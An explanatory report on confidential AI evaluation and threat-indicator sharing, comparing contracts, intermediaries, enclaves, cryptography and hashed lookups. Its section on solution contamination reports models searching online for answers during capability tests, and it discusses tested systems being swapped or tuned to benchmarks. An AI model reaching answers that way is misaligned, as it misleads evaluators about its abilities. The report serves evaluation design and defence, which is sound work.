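# Sharing sensitive AI test data and threat indicators through secure enclaves and hashed lookups

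## What is shared, and from whom it must be hidden

Organisations that test AI systems, or track how people misuse them, hold data that is most useful while few people have seen it. An unpublished exam question for a chatbot measures little once the chatbot has trained on the answer, and a list of a fraudster's accounts loses its use once the fraudster reads it. Yet a developer's model has to answer the questions, and another company has to check its own customers against the list. Two types of technique allow this without handing over the data in readable form. One runs the work inside an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates to keep the machine's operator from reading it. The other replaces each piece of data with a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint, and lets the parties compare hashes.

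### The problem of mutual privacy

An external test of an AI system involves at least two organisations. The model owner, whose model is being tested, wants to keep secret the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The evaluator, for instance a government institute, does the testing and wants to keep its test items secret. A test item is one question or task, with its reference answer or grading rule.

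If the evaluator sends its questions through the model owner's programming interface (API), the online service through which customers use the model, they arrive on the owner's servers in readable form and the owner can record them. If the test runs on the evaluator's machines, the owner has to hand over the weights, and anyone who copies them has the product. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same trade-off from the side of a model owner, Google. It adds that contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which the owner agrees not to record what the evaluator sends, have long kept outside test prompts confidential.

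An evaluator has to take that on trust. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that some developers offer such terms to certain customers, but that it is unclear whether the terms cover external evaluations or whether anyone could verify this. This doubt has led some benchmark makers to withhold test data. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set, which they accepted might leak, and did not send their fully private set through the interface.

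Bucknall and colleagues also define the problem formally. Let *M* be the model owner and *E* the evaluator. *P*(M) is the information the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*(E) is the information held by the owner that the evaluator needs for the test. A privacy problem exists if *P*(M) and *R*(E) overlap. The problem is mutual if *P*(E), what the evaluator wants to hide, also overlaps with *R*(M), what the owner needs from the evaluator.

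On the owner's side the list of possible secrets is long:

- the weights, the architecture and the training methods
- the training data, which may contain personal or copyrighted material
- the procedure for generating answers, and the details of the safeguards
- the exact version of the model under test.

Evaluators may want a version of the model without safeguards, to see the most it can do, or the probabilities behind each answer, so that they need fewer repeated runs. They also need some proof that the version they tested is the one the public will use.

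The evaluator's own secrets are its test items and, in some cases, its methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions case, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from inputs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

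The model owner needs assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and protects whatever access it receives. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the questions, which the evaluator wants to hide and the owner has no particular use for. Much of the conflict would go away if the owner could get the same assurance without watching.

Keeping tests secret raises two objections. Outsiders cannot scrutinise a test they cannot see, so a bad question may go unnoticed. Secrecy also keeps developers from helping, though they know their own models best. After one early audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors more had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer the first objection by proposing that evaluators be accredited and that tests be only as secret as the subject is sensitive. They answer the second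 by arguing that deeper access to the model would bring most of the benefit of collaboration, though evaluators might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on institutions and access that evaluators mostly lack. External testing rests largely on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

### Test items and threat indicators

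A harmless test item might be "Which part of a cell produces most of its chemical energy?", with "the mitochondrion" as the reference answer. A dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, uses items of the same form on subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. These questions can be hazardous even without their answers, because a reader can learn from them which steps are difficult and worth researching. Trials of new testing methods therefore tend to use stand-ins. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic rehearsed a confidential evaluation with a public set of biology questions and GPT-2, an old and freely available model.

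A threat indicator is a piece of data that identifies an attack or an attacker, such as an address, a file, an account or a prompt. Suppose an AI company finds that someone is using an account on its chatbot to write fake parcel-delivery notices, all of which link to the web address parcel-refund.example. The company wants to know whether other AI companies have seen the same address. If it publishes the address, the fraudster learns of the discovery and registers a new one. If it also circulates the account holder's email address, it may expose an innocent customer whose account the fraudster had taken over.

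Test items and threat indicators need different handling. An evaluator can keep a test item private between tests without losing anything. An indicator protects other companies only if they can check against it, often within hours, and it may be out of date soon afterwards. Many indicators are also short and follow a known pattern, which makes them much easier to guess than a paragraph-long question.

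### Who could misuse the data

Five parties could use the data in ways its holder does not want. The table lists what each could do and what incentive it would have. A party's inclusion does not imply wrongdoing.

| Party | What it could do with test items | What it could do with threat indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Reuse an evaluator's questions in a rival audit, or train their own models on them | Learn who a company's customers are and how much abuse it suffers |
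| The model owner | Train on the items, tune the model to the metric, or supply a different version for the test | Learn which accounts another company suspects, and why |
| The host, which operates the physical machine and is usually a cloud provider | Read or copy whatever its machines hold in plain form, by choice or under a legal order | Do the same, and also see who consults the list and how often |
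| Outside attackers | Use hazardous items as a guide, or steal weights stored beside them | Find out that defenders have noticed them, and change accounts or addresses |
| The system under test | Look up the answers during the run, or repeat the items in later output | Repeat entries in its output, if a company uses an AI system to do the checking |

Competition affects evaluators as well as developers. Beers and Toner suggest that private auditing firms could stay in business more easily if they could treat their prompts as intellectual property, which they cannot do if every client sees them. One company may also fill two roles, as in the 2026 pilot with a Gemini model, where Google owned both the model and the cloud on which the test ran.

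### Hidden from training and hidden during a run

"Hidden from the system" can mean that the test items stay out of the model's training data, or that the model can't get the answers while it takes the test. An item can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a question written yesterday cannot be in the training data of a model released last month, but the model may still find the answer online if it has a web browser, or open the file where the grader stores it.

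There are well-documented cases of models finding solutions during a test run. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and its examples include models that found walkthroughs of hacking exercises on the internet. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, also reports that models have searched online for existing solutions during capability tests. Hiding the items from the model owner does not prevent this. The evaluator also has to block or limit network access and keep the reference answers where the model cannot open them.

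### How much contamination changes a score

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score on the test. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 open models predicted the exact wording of two public mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and paraphrases of them. About half of the models appeared to have trained on the benchmarks' practice questions, which is not necessarily improper. Some test questions also appeared to have leaked, since one small model, Qwen-1.8B, completed every sampled run of words in 25 MATH test items.

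Xu and colleagues also distinguish an input leak, which exposes only the question, from an input-output leak, which exposes the answer too. Testing through a developer's API can cause at most an input leak if the evaluator does the grading. This gives some protection, but a developer with capable staff can write the missing answers.

More direct evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had tested whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human-written fix or word-for-word details of the task description. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

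Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a preprint, let four public base models (models that have had only their first, general stage of training) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although nothing in the input contained them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong:

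| Model | Reported average | Average with leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The model in first place dropped to last. The drop only roughly measures how much the leaks had inflated its score. A model could probably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, so the correction subtracts too much. It also doesn't count leaks that the method fails to trigger.

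Grading rules can leak, just as questions can. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 63 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents. An automatic judge found that in 9 of the tasks, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but two of them disagree on whether rewording test questions removes the advantage of having seen them in training. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers eliminated the gain.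 *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used four-option tasks in which only a leaked fact identified the right answer, and trained two versions of each model so that, for every task, one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased ones.

The results probably differ because the experiments leaked different things. A solution memorised as a string of words fails when the prompt changes, but a memorised fact still applies. Rewording old questions therefore doesn't reliably fix a leaked test. Neither set of numbers applies directly to a commercial model, because Schaeffer and colleagues used one benchmark and models of at most 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Singh repeated each leaked fact dozens of times in training.

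None of these studies caught a model owner training on private items that an evaluator had sent through an API. The leaks in existing models all involve widely circulated benchmarks. The thresholds in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment suggest that one accidental copy in a server log might barely change a score, but a developer that wanted a higher score could repeat the copy as often as it liked. The main reasons to hide items from the model owner are therefore that the owner has an incentive to train on them and the evaluator can't check whether it did. For hazardous items, another reason is the harm that any leak could cause.

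### Hashes, encryption and enclaves

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. It is easy to compute, and the same input always gives the same result. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" becomes a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" becomes an unrelated string that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the data, but someone can guess the data, hash the guess and check whether the fingerprints match. This is a serious weakness for anything as predictable as a telephone number.

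Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Data needs this protection in storage, in transit across a network, and in use, while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data well in storage and in transit, but a processor normally needs data unscrambled in memory to compute on it, and whoever controls the machine can read it there. A test item can therefore reach a cloud server encrypted and still be readable by the host when the test begins.

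An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only for the software running inside, so the host's administrators and operating system can read only encrypted data. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of which software the enclave is running, which the parties check before they send any secrets. Beers and Toner report that in the trial with GPT-2, the enclave held both the model and the biology questions, and it produced certificates showing that it had run only the evaluation code both sides had approved. The two sides still had to trust the chip's maker and the code they had approved.

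## Choosing between a contract, a trusted intermediary, an enclave and cryptography

An enclave is one of several ways to run a test on data that someone wants to hide. A signed promise costs less. Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it is far too slow for large models. Five questions settle most of the choice:

1. Is the task a lookup or the running of a model? Checking whether a web address is on a list takes a comparison, which hashed lookups handle cheaply. A chatbot performs billions of multiplications to answer one test item, and the protection has to cover all of them.
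2. Who must not see what? If the weights are public, the evaluator can download the model and run it on its own machines, so the model owner never sees the test items. If both sides have secrets, neither can simply run the test alone.
3. How large is the model? Contracts and enclaves work for large models. Cryptographic methods are practical only for small ones.
4. Who must be able to check the result? The two parties may accept a score that they produced together, but a regulator who was not involved needs separate evidence.
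5. What happens if the secret leaks once? An evaluator can replace an ordinary test item by writing another. Nobody can recall leaked weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023 and which then appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

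### Contracts and zero-logging

In the cheapest design, the evaluator sends the test items through the model owner's ordinary API, and a contract forbids the owner from recording them or training on them. This needs no new software, works with a model of any size and leaves the weights with the owner. However, the evaluator has to trust the owner to honor the contract.

An explicit promise is still better than the standard terms of service. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of published research in which 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers behind those papers had used services whose terms did not rule out training on user input. The review counted about 4.7 million exposed test items from 263 benchmarks.

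Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, a written scope of work, and rules against conflicts of interest. They add that such clauses should not weaken whistleblower protections. A penalty deters breaches only if the evaluator has some chance of discovering them, and it rarely does. Contracts alone therefore suit items whose loss would do the evaluator little harm.

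### Intermediaries and secure sites

A trusted intermediary receives both the weights and the test items, runs the test on its own machines and returns the score. The model runs at full speed because nothing has to stay encrypted while it runs. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral body that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what that side needs to know. They expect this to be politically difficult, since model owners would have to give up some control, and the body would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. It would also be an attractive target, because one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose both sides' secrets.

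A secure site is a guarded building where the operator controls who touches the machines and what leaves. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to remote testing because it lowers the risk that someone copies the weights or training data. But they call it "currently unfeasible" because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. They propose voluntary visits until such an agency exists. These obstacles matter less when a national institute tests a model from its own country.

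A test site mainly protects whoever runs it. If the test runs on the model owner's machines at the owner's premises, the owner can read the test items. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same problem with several proposals for deeper access, which keep the model's weights on the developer's servers but do not protect the evaluator.

### Enclaves

An enclave removes the need for an honest intermediary, but the parties must still trust the chip, its maker and the code they approved. Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can hide a model's architecture as well as its weights, but Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which the evaluator could see the architecture.

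Large models run in enclaves with little added delay. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports less than 20% added delay in processor enclaves, in tests on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters (individual weights). It calls enclaves the "only pragmatic solution" for protecting a language model while it runs. Six months earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had written that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

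### Three ways to compute on hidden numbers

Cryptographic methods do not depend on a protected chip. In a simple example, the model owner holds the number 37, the evaluator holds 25, and they want the total without showing each other their numbers. They keep only the last two digits of every result, so 137 counts as 37.

In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its number into random-looking shares. The owner draws a random number, 81, and works out that the other share must be 56, because 81 + 56 = 137. It keeps 81 and sends 56 to the evaluator. The evaluator splits 25 into 64 and 61, sends 64 and keeps 61. Each then adds up the shares it holds:

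| | Share of 37 | Share of 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the model owner | 81 | 64 | 45 |
| Held by the evaluator | 56 | 61 | 17 |

They exchange the totals and get 45 + 17 = 62, the right answer. The evaluator learned nothing from the share 56, since it could have come from any starting number. But the evaluator can subtract its own 25 from 62 and learn that the owner had 37. Multi-party computation cannot hide what a party can work out from the output and its own input. A single score on a thousand questions reveals much less than this sum.

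A language model also needs multiplication, which takes more work. The parties start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply two hidden numbers *x* and *y*, they reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random, and then use

*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

Each party can work out its share of the right-hand side from the shares it already holds. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages. According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), operations such as softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, take several rounds of messages and account for most of the running time.

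Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that only the other can decrypt. In a toy version of the same sum, the evaluator adds a secret key, 64, to its number, 25, and sends the result, 89. The owner adds 37 to get 126, drops the first digit, and sends back 26. The evaluator subtracts its key to get −38, then adds 100 because the result is negative, which gives the correct sum, 62. The owner has seen only 89. Real schemes can multiply as well, and the parties don't have to exchange messages during the calculation. But the encrypted data is much larger than the original, and after a limited number of successive multiplications the computer has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping.

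A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose each party had published a sealed commitment to its number, so that it could not change the number later. A proof could then convince a regulator that the sealed numbers add up to 62 without revealing that they are 37 and 25. This helps outsiders check a result, but whoever constructs the proof normally has to know the data. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for auditing AI models with such proofs let the model owner see the whole audit, so the proposals protect the model's weights but not the test items. Tlaie and Farrell wrote that it was not yet known whether the existing proposals would scale to the most advanced language models.

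### What TRUCE measured

TRUCE is an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India for testing models on private benchmarks. It covers five situations, which differ in whom the parties trust:

- If the evaluator trusts the model owner, it sends the test items through the owner's API.
- If the model is open, the evaluator runs it privately, and others trust the evaluator to report the score correctly.
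- If both sides trust a third party, that party receives the model and the test items and runs the test.
- If they trust the hardware instead, they send both to an enclave.
- If they trust neither each other nor an outsider, they use EzPC, a multi-party computation system.

Rajore and colleagues timed the trusted third party, the enclave and cryptography on four models, using cloud machines with Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The third party's machine ran without special protection, so its speed is the baseline. For EzPC, the cryptographic option, they used two machines connected at 24 gigabits per second.

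| Model and task | Third party, seconds per item | Enclave, seconds per item | EzPC, seconds per item | EzPC compared with third party | EzPC data traffic, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, recognising images | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | about 600 times slower | 3.2 terabytes |
| BERT-Base, judging sentiment | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | about 965 times slower | 1.4 terabytes |
| Airavata, a Hindi language model, comparing sentences | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | about 1,460 times slower | 75.7 terabytes |
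| Llama2-7B, predicting a word | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | about 230 times slower | 199 terabytes |

For Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the enclave added about 1% to the running time. EzPC would lengthen the full test of 5,153 items from under five minutes to about 17.5 hours. It also moved about 39 gigabytes between the machines for each item, roughly as much as the link could carry in the time each item took, so faster processors alone would not help much. For BERT-Base, a small model that classifies text, the full test would take about 40 minutes with EzPC, which is manageable.

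Rajore and colleagues call EzPC's overhead "tractable". That is fair for these tasks, where the answer is only a label or a word, but a chatbot that writes several paragraphs has to repeat the computation for every token (a word or piece of a word). The timings are averages over ten samples, so small differences between the third party and the enclave mean little. EzPC also reveals the model's architecture to everyone involved. Its guarantee holds even if the parties are curious about each other's data, but only if both follow the agreed protocol.

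### Private inference in 2025 and 2026

Cryptographic methods have improved since TRUCE, but they have so far run only models much smaller than the largest. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems, published between 2022 and 2026, that run language models or related models under multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or a mix of the two. The largest model run with conventional protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. The largest unprotected models have since passed a trillion. Two newer systems handled larger models with compromises. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but only about 2.8 billion are active for each token. FLUTE ran one with 70 billion but encrypted only part of the computation.

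It is not possible to name a single fastest system, because the published tests differ in hardware, networks and security assumptions. Of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found one that they could compare directly. They did collect the published cost of generating one token with four leading systems, and estimated the cost for larger models:

| Method and system | Published, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Estimated, 70 billion | Estimated, 405 billion |
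|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party computation with a dealer (Sigma), preparation excluded | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three-party computation (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption and two-party computation (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS), averaged over 32 simultaneous queries | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
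| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS), one query | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters produces a token in tens of milliseconds. At Sigma's estimated speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than six hours. The estimates are extrapolated from smaller models, in some cases from a single measurement, so they could be far off, but only an error of a factor of a thousand or more would change the choice of design.

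Sigma's times also leave out the preparation. A separate party, the dealer, first has to generate about 1.4 terabytes of random keys per query for a model with 70 billion parameters. Sending them over a fast local network would take around 20 minutes. A dealer that colluded with one side could uncover the other side's data, so the fastest of these methods again relies on an honest intermediary, although this one never receives the weights or test items.

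Newer work has reduced running time and traffic only modestly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the protocol TRUCE used in its EzPC tests, with 9% to 16% less traffic. If the largest speedup carried over to TRUCE's Llama test, the time per item would fall from 12 seconds to about 8. The standard setting in *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input, so a double-blind evaluation would need additional protection for the weights.

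*ENSI* (2025) describes a homomorphic encryption system that is more than twice as fast as NEXUS. Bootstrapping takes 1% of its running time, compared with 62.3% in NEXUS. However, the model has only 700 million parameters, and the reported time is an average over a batch of 32 inputs.

Most of these systems also assume that participants follow the protocol. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues count, 55 protect against a party who follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, and only 4 protect against one who cheats. A model owner with a strong interest in the score might well cheat, so weak protection against cheating, as well as slow speed, is an obstacle to using these methods for audits.

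### Where vetting and procedure do the work

All of these designs depend on people who hold passwords, approve code and read results. The framework by Hurel and colleagues sorts safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual controls, and lists enclaves as a defence against model theft and accidental exposure. It comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

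Other risks need different measures. If an employee leaves an evaluation company but keeps a working login, an enclave will still accept it because the software cannot detect that the person has left. The framework therefore recommends access that expires automatically, regular reviews of who can log in, a checklist for departing staff and an end date in the contract. It also calls for staff screening, security training and multifactor authentication. If evaluators discover a dangerous capability, the contract should require them to tell the developer within a set number of hours.

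Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to copy large volumes of data from Salesforce customers who had given the chatbot access to their systems. Encrypted memory offers little protection against an attacker who logs in with valid credentials.

The framework is less useful for protecting an evaluator from a developer. It rates the risk of accidental leaks of evaluation data and results as high. But most of its categories concern theft or misuse of the model, and it makes the developer responsible for every technical control. An evaluator that wants to hide its test items from the developer has to control some of the safeguards itself, including the keys to its data. Hurel and colleagues describe their risk ratings, which rest partly on expert judgement, as indicative.

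### Classified and export-controlled test items

Some test items on weapons or cyberattacks may be classified or subject to export controls. An enclave can stop the host from reading an item, but putting the item on the host's machine may still be illegal. Governments generally allow classified material only on systems they have approved for it, so the evaluator would need approval for the particular cloud service even if it uses an enclave.

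Export law is less clear. Since 2016 the US Export Administration Regulations have not treated sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, no third party receives the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries. An enclave has to decrypt a test item to use it, and it is unclear whether this meets the conditions when the machine is abroad or foreign staff operate it. The RUSI framework doesn't settle this because it excludes testing by government regulators. An evaluator should get a written decision from the responsible authority before uploading sensitive items, and can rehearse in the cloud with harmless ones in the meantime.

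### Five needs and a design for each

The table assumes that the parties also vet their staff and sign a contract. A blind lookup is a query that the list holder answers without learning what was asked.

| Need | Suggested design | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI companies want to know whether both have seen the same fraudulent web address | Blind lookup | That each company submits only genuine queries and limits how many it makes |
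| An evaluator wants to put ordinary, replaceable questions to a commercial chatbot | The owner's API, with a contract that forbids logging and training | The model owner |
| An evaluator wants to put hazardous but unclassified items to a large model with secret weights | Enclave | The chip maker, the approved code and the people who hold credentials |
| A government institute wants to test a model with classified items | Secure site approved for that level of secrecy, with the model brought to it | The site's operator and staff, including with the weights |
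| A hospital and a software company want to test a small classifier, and neither will trust a chip maker or an intermediary with its data | Multi-party computation | That both follow the protocol, and that any dealer stays independent |

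## Sharing threat indicators as hashes

Suppose three AI companies want to warn one another about fraudulent web addresses without passing the addresses around. One of them has found parcel-refund.example in a customer's chats. In the simplest scheme they exchange hashes:

1. The companies agree on one way to write an address, for example in lower case and without "https://", and on one hash function, such as SHA-256. Otherwise the same address could produce a different hash at each company.
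2. Each company hashes the addresses it has found and sends the hashes to a coordinator, with a label such as "phishing" and a date.
3. The coordinator merges the hashes into one list and sends it to all three.
4. Each company hashes the addresses that appear on its own service and looks for them in the list.
5. If a hash matches, the company already knows which address it stands for, because it has just computed the hash from that address. It investigates and decides what to do.

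A company that has never seen parcel-refund.example receives only a hash of the address, which is supposed to be useless to the company. The hash offers less protection the easier the address is to guess.

### Existing programmes

The best-known programmes share hashes of images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that grew out of an alliance of technology companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, covering roughly 330,000 distinct images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. Members that use it or are connecting to it include YouTube, Microsoft, Discord and Zoom. Each member applies its own rules to matches, so a match does not automatically lead to removal.

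Mistakes in a hashed list are hard to find because a member can't see what another member's hash stands for without having a matching file. GIFCT lets members record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of the hashes had feedback at the end of 2024. Nearly all of that feedback was positive, but it is weak evidence about the other 98%. Some members also withdraw hashes after deleting the original files, because they can no longer check whether the hashes are correct.

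The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, has its own staff look at every item. They assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*, and its hash list gained 317,101 new items that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Human review costs far more than merging lists automatically, but a wrong entry could lead a company to accuse an innocent person of a serious crime.

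Security teams also exchange indicators through platforms such as MISP, an open-source system for sharing information about attacks. They commonly share hashes of malicious files, but send network addresses in readable form so that recipients can block them. Every member of the group receives the full list, which works when the members trust each other.

AI developers have begun to share indicators more recently. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants in the pilot. They may share three kinds of information:

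- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, including information about attackers and technical indicators of attacks
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks and that it planned to include other AI companies.

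The Forum has not published how many indicators its members exchange or the technical method they use, so it is unclear whether they hash anything. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), also found the details of implementation and use unclear. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting attempts to copy their models. This second-hand account gives no technical detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have also said in their public misuse reports that they pass indicators directly to other companies.

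At least one AI developer has joined an established hash-sharing organisation. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among seven new members, though membership doesn't show that Anthropic uses the organisation's hash database.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of internet address, is a number with 32 bits. There are therefore 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Someone who wants to know which address a hash stands for can hash all of them and compare the results. A single high-end graphics card can compute ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so this takes

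4.3 billion ÷ 10 billion per second = 0.43 seconds.

One pass is enough to identify every IPv4 address on the list, however long the list is.

Other indicators are no safer if an attacker can list the likely values. *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed*, by Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, describes a collection of stolen login details that he processed in late 2025. It contained 1,957,476,021 different email addresses, and criminals had already published it. Anyone with a copy could hash every address in a fifth of a second and learn which ones appear on a hashed list of suspicious accounts.

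| Indicator | Values to try | Time at ten billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Email address in that stolen collection | 1.96 billion | 0.2 seconds |
| IPv4 address | 4.3 billion | 0.43 seconds |
| Ten-digit telephone number | 10 billion | 1 second |
| File containing 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>21</sup> years |

As the last row shows, hashing works well for long, unpredictable files because nobody can work out such a file from its hash by trying every possibility. But someone who already has the file can hash it and look for the hash in the list, so the author of a malicious program could still find out that defenders have noticed it.

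Hunt's *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity* describes a full hash of an email address or password as "pseudonymous", because anyone can test a guess against it. A company that shares hashed customer email addresses should therefore protect the list almost as carefully as the addresses themselves.

### Salts, slow hashes and shared keys

A salt is a random value the software adds to data before hashing it. Websites store passwords with a different salt for each user, so an attacker has to crack each password separately and cannot use a table of hashes prepared in advance.

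Salting does much less to protect a shared list. Members need the salt to compare their own data with the list, so everyone who receives the list also receives the salt. If all entries have the same salt, an attacker can add it to each guess and still finish in 0.43 seconds. If each of a million entries has its own salt, identifying all of them takes up to a million passes, or about five days on the same graphics card, but identifying any single entry still takes less than half a second. Honest members also have to do a million times as much work, because they must hash each address they see with every salt.

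A slow hash makes each guess take more computation. Argon2, for example, needs a lot of memory as well as time, which reduces the advantage of graphics cards. Suppose the members set it to take a tenth of a second per hash on one processor core. Trying every IPv4 address would then take almost 14 years on one core, or five days on a thousand rented ones. At five cents per core-hour, that would cost about $6,000. A criminal gang might not pay this to read a list of addresses it could replace within a day, but a government or a competitor could easily afford it.

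An attacker rarely needs to try every address. Checking 10,000 particular customers takes less than 17 minutes on a single core, but a member that checks ten million addresses a day has to keep about 12 cores running around the clock. A slow hash is worth using if members make few queries and the data is fairly hard to guess, but it does little to protect a telephone number.

A keyed hash combines the data with a secret key, so nobody without the key can test a guess about the data. If the key has 256 random bits, an outsider who steals the list can't find the key by trying every possibility. Using a key adds almost no computing time.

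But every member needs the key to hash its own data, and any member can use it to guess the others' entries as fast as before. One dishonest employee can do this without leaving a trace on anyone else's systems. If someone publishes the key, everybody who kept a copy of the list can read its guessable entries. The members can change the key and hash their indicators again, but this doesn't protect old copies. Because they all hold the same key, they may never find out who leaked it.

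Shared keys therefore suit a small group whose members trust one another and mainly fear outsiders. A larger group could give the key to one operator, who hashes data for members on request. The operator would see every query unless the group uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a protocol that lets the operator apply the key without seeing the data.

### Asking with part of a hash

In all of these schemes, the members hold the whole list. Services that check for stolen passwords usually keep the list on a server instead, and a user sends only the beginning of a hash. The most widely used, Have I Been Pwned's Pwned Passwords, answers about 18 billion queries a month, according to Hunt's *HIBP Mega Update*.

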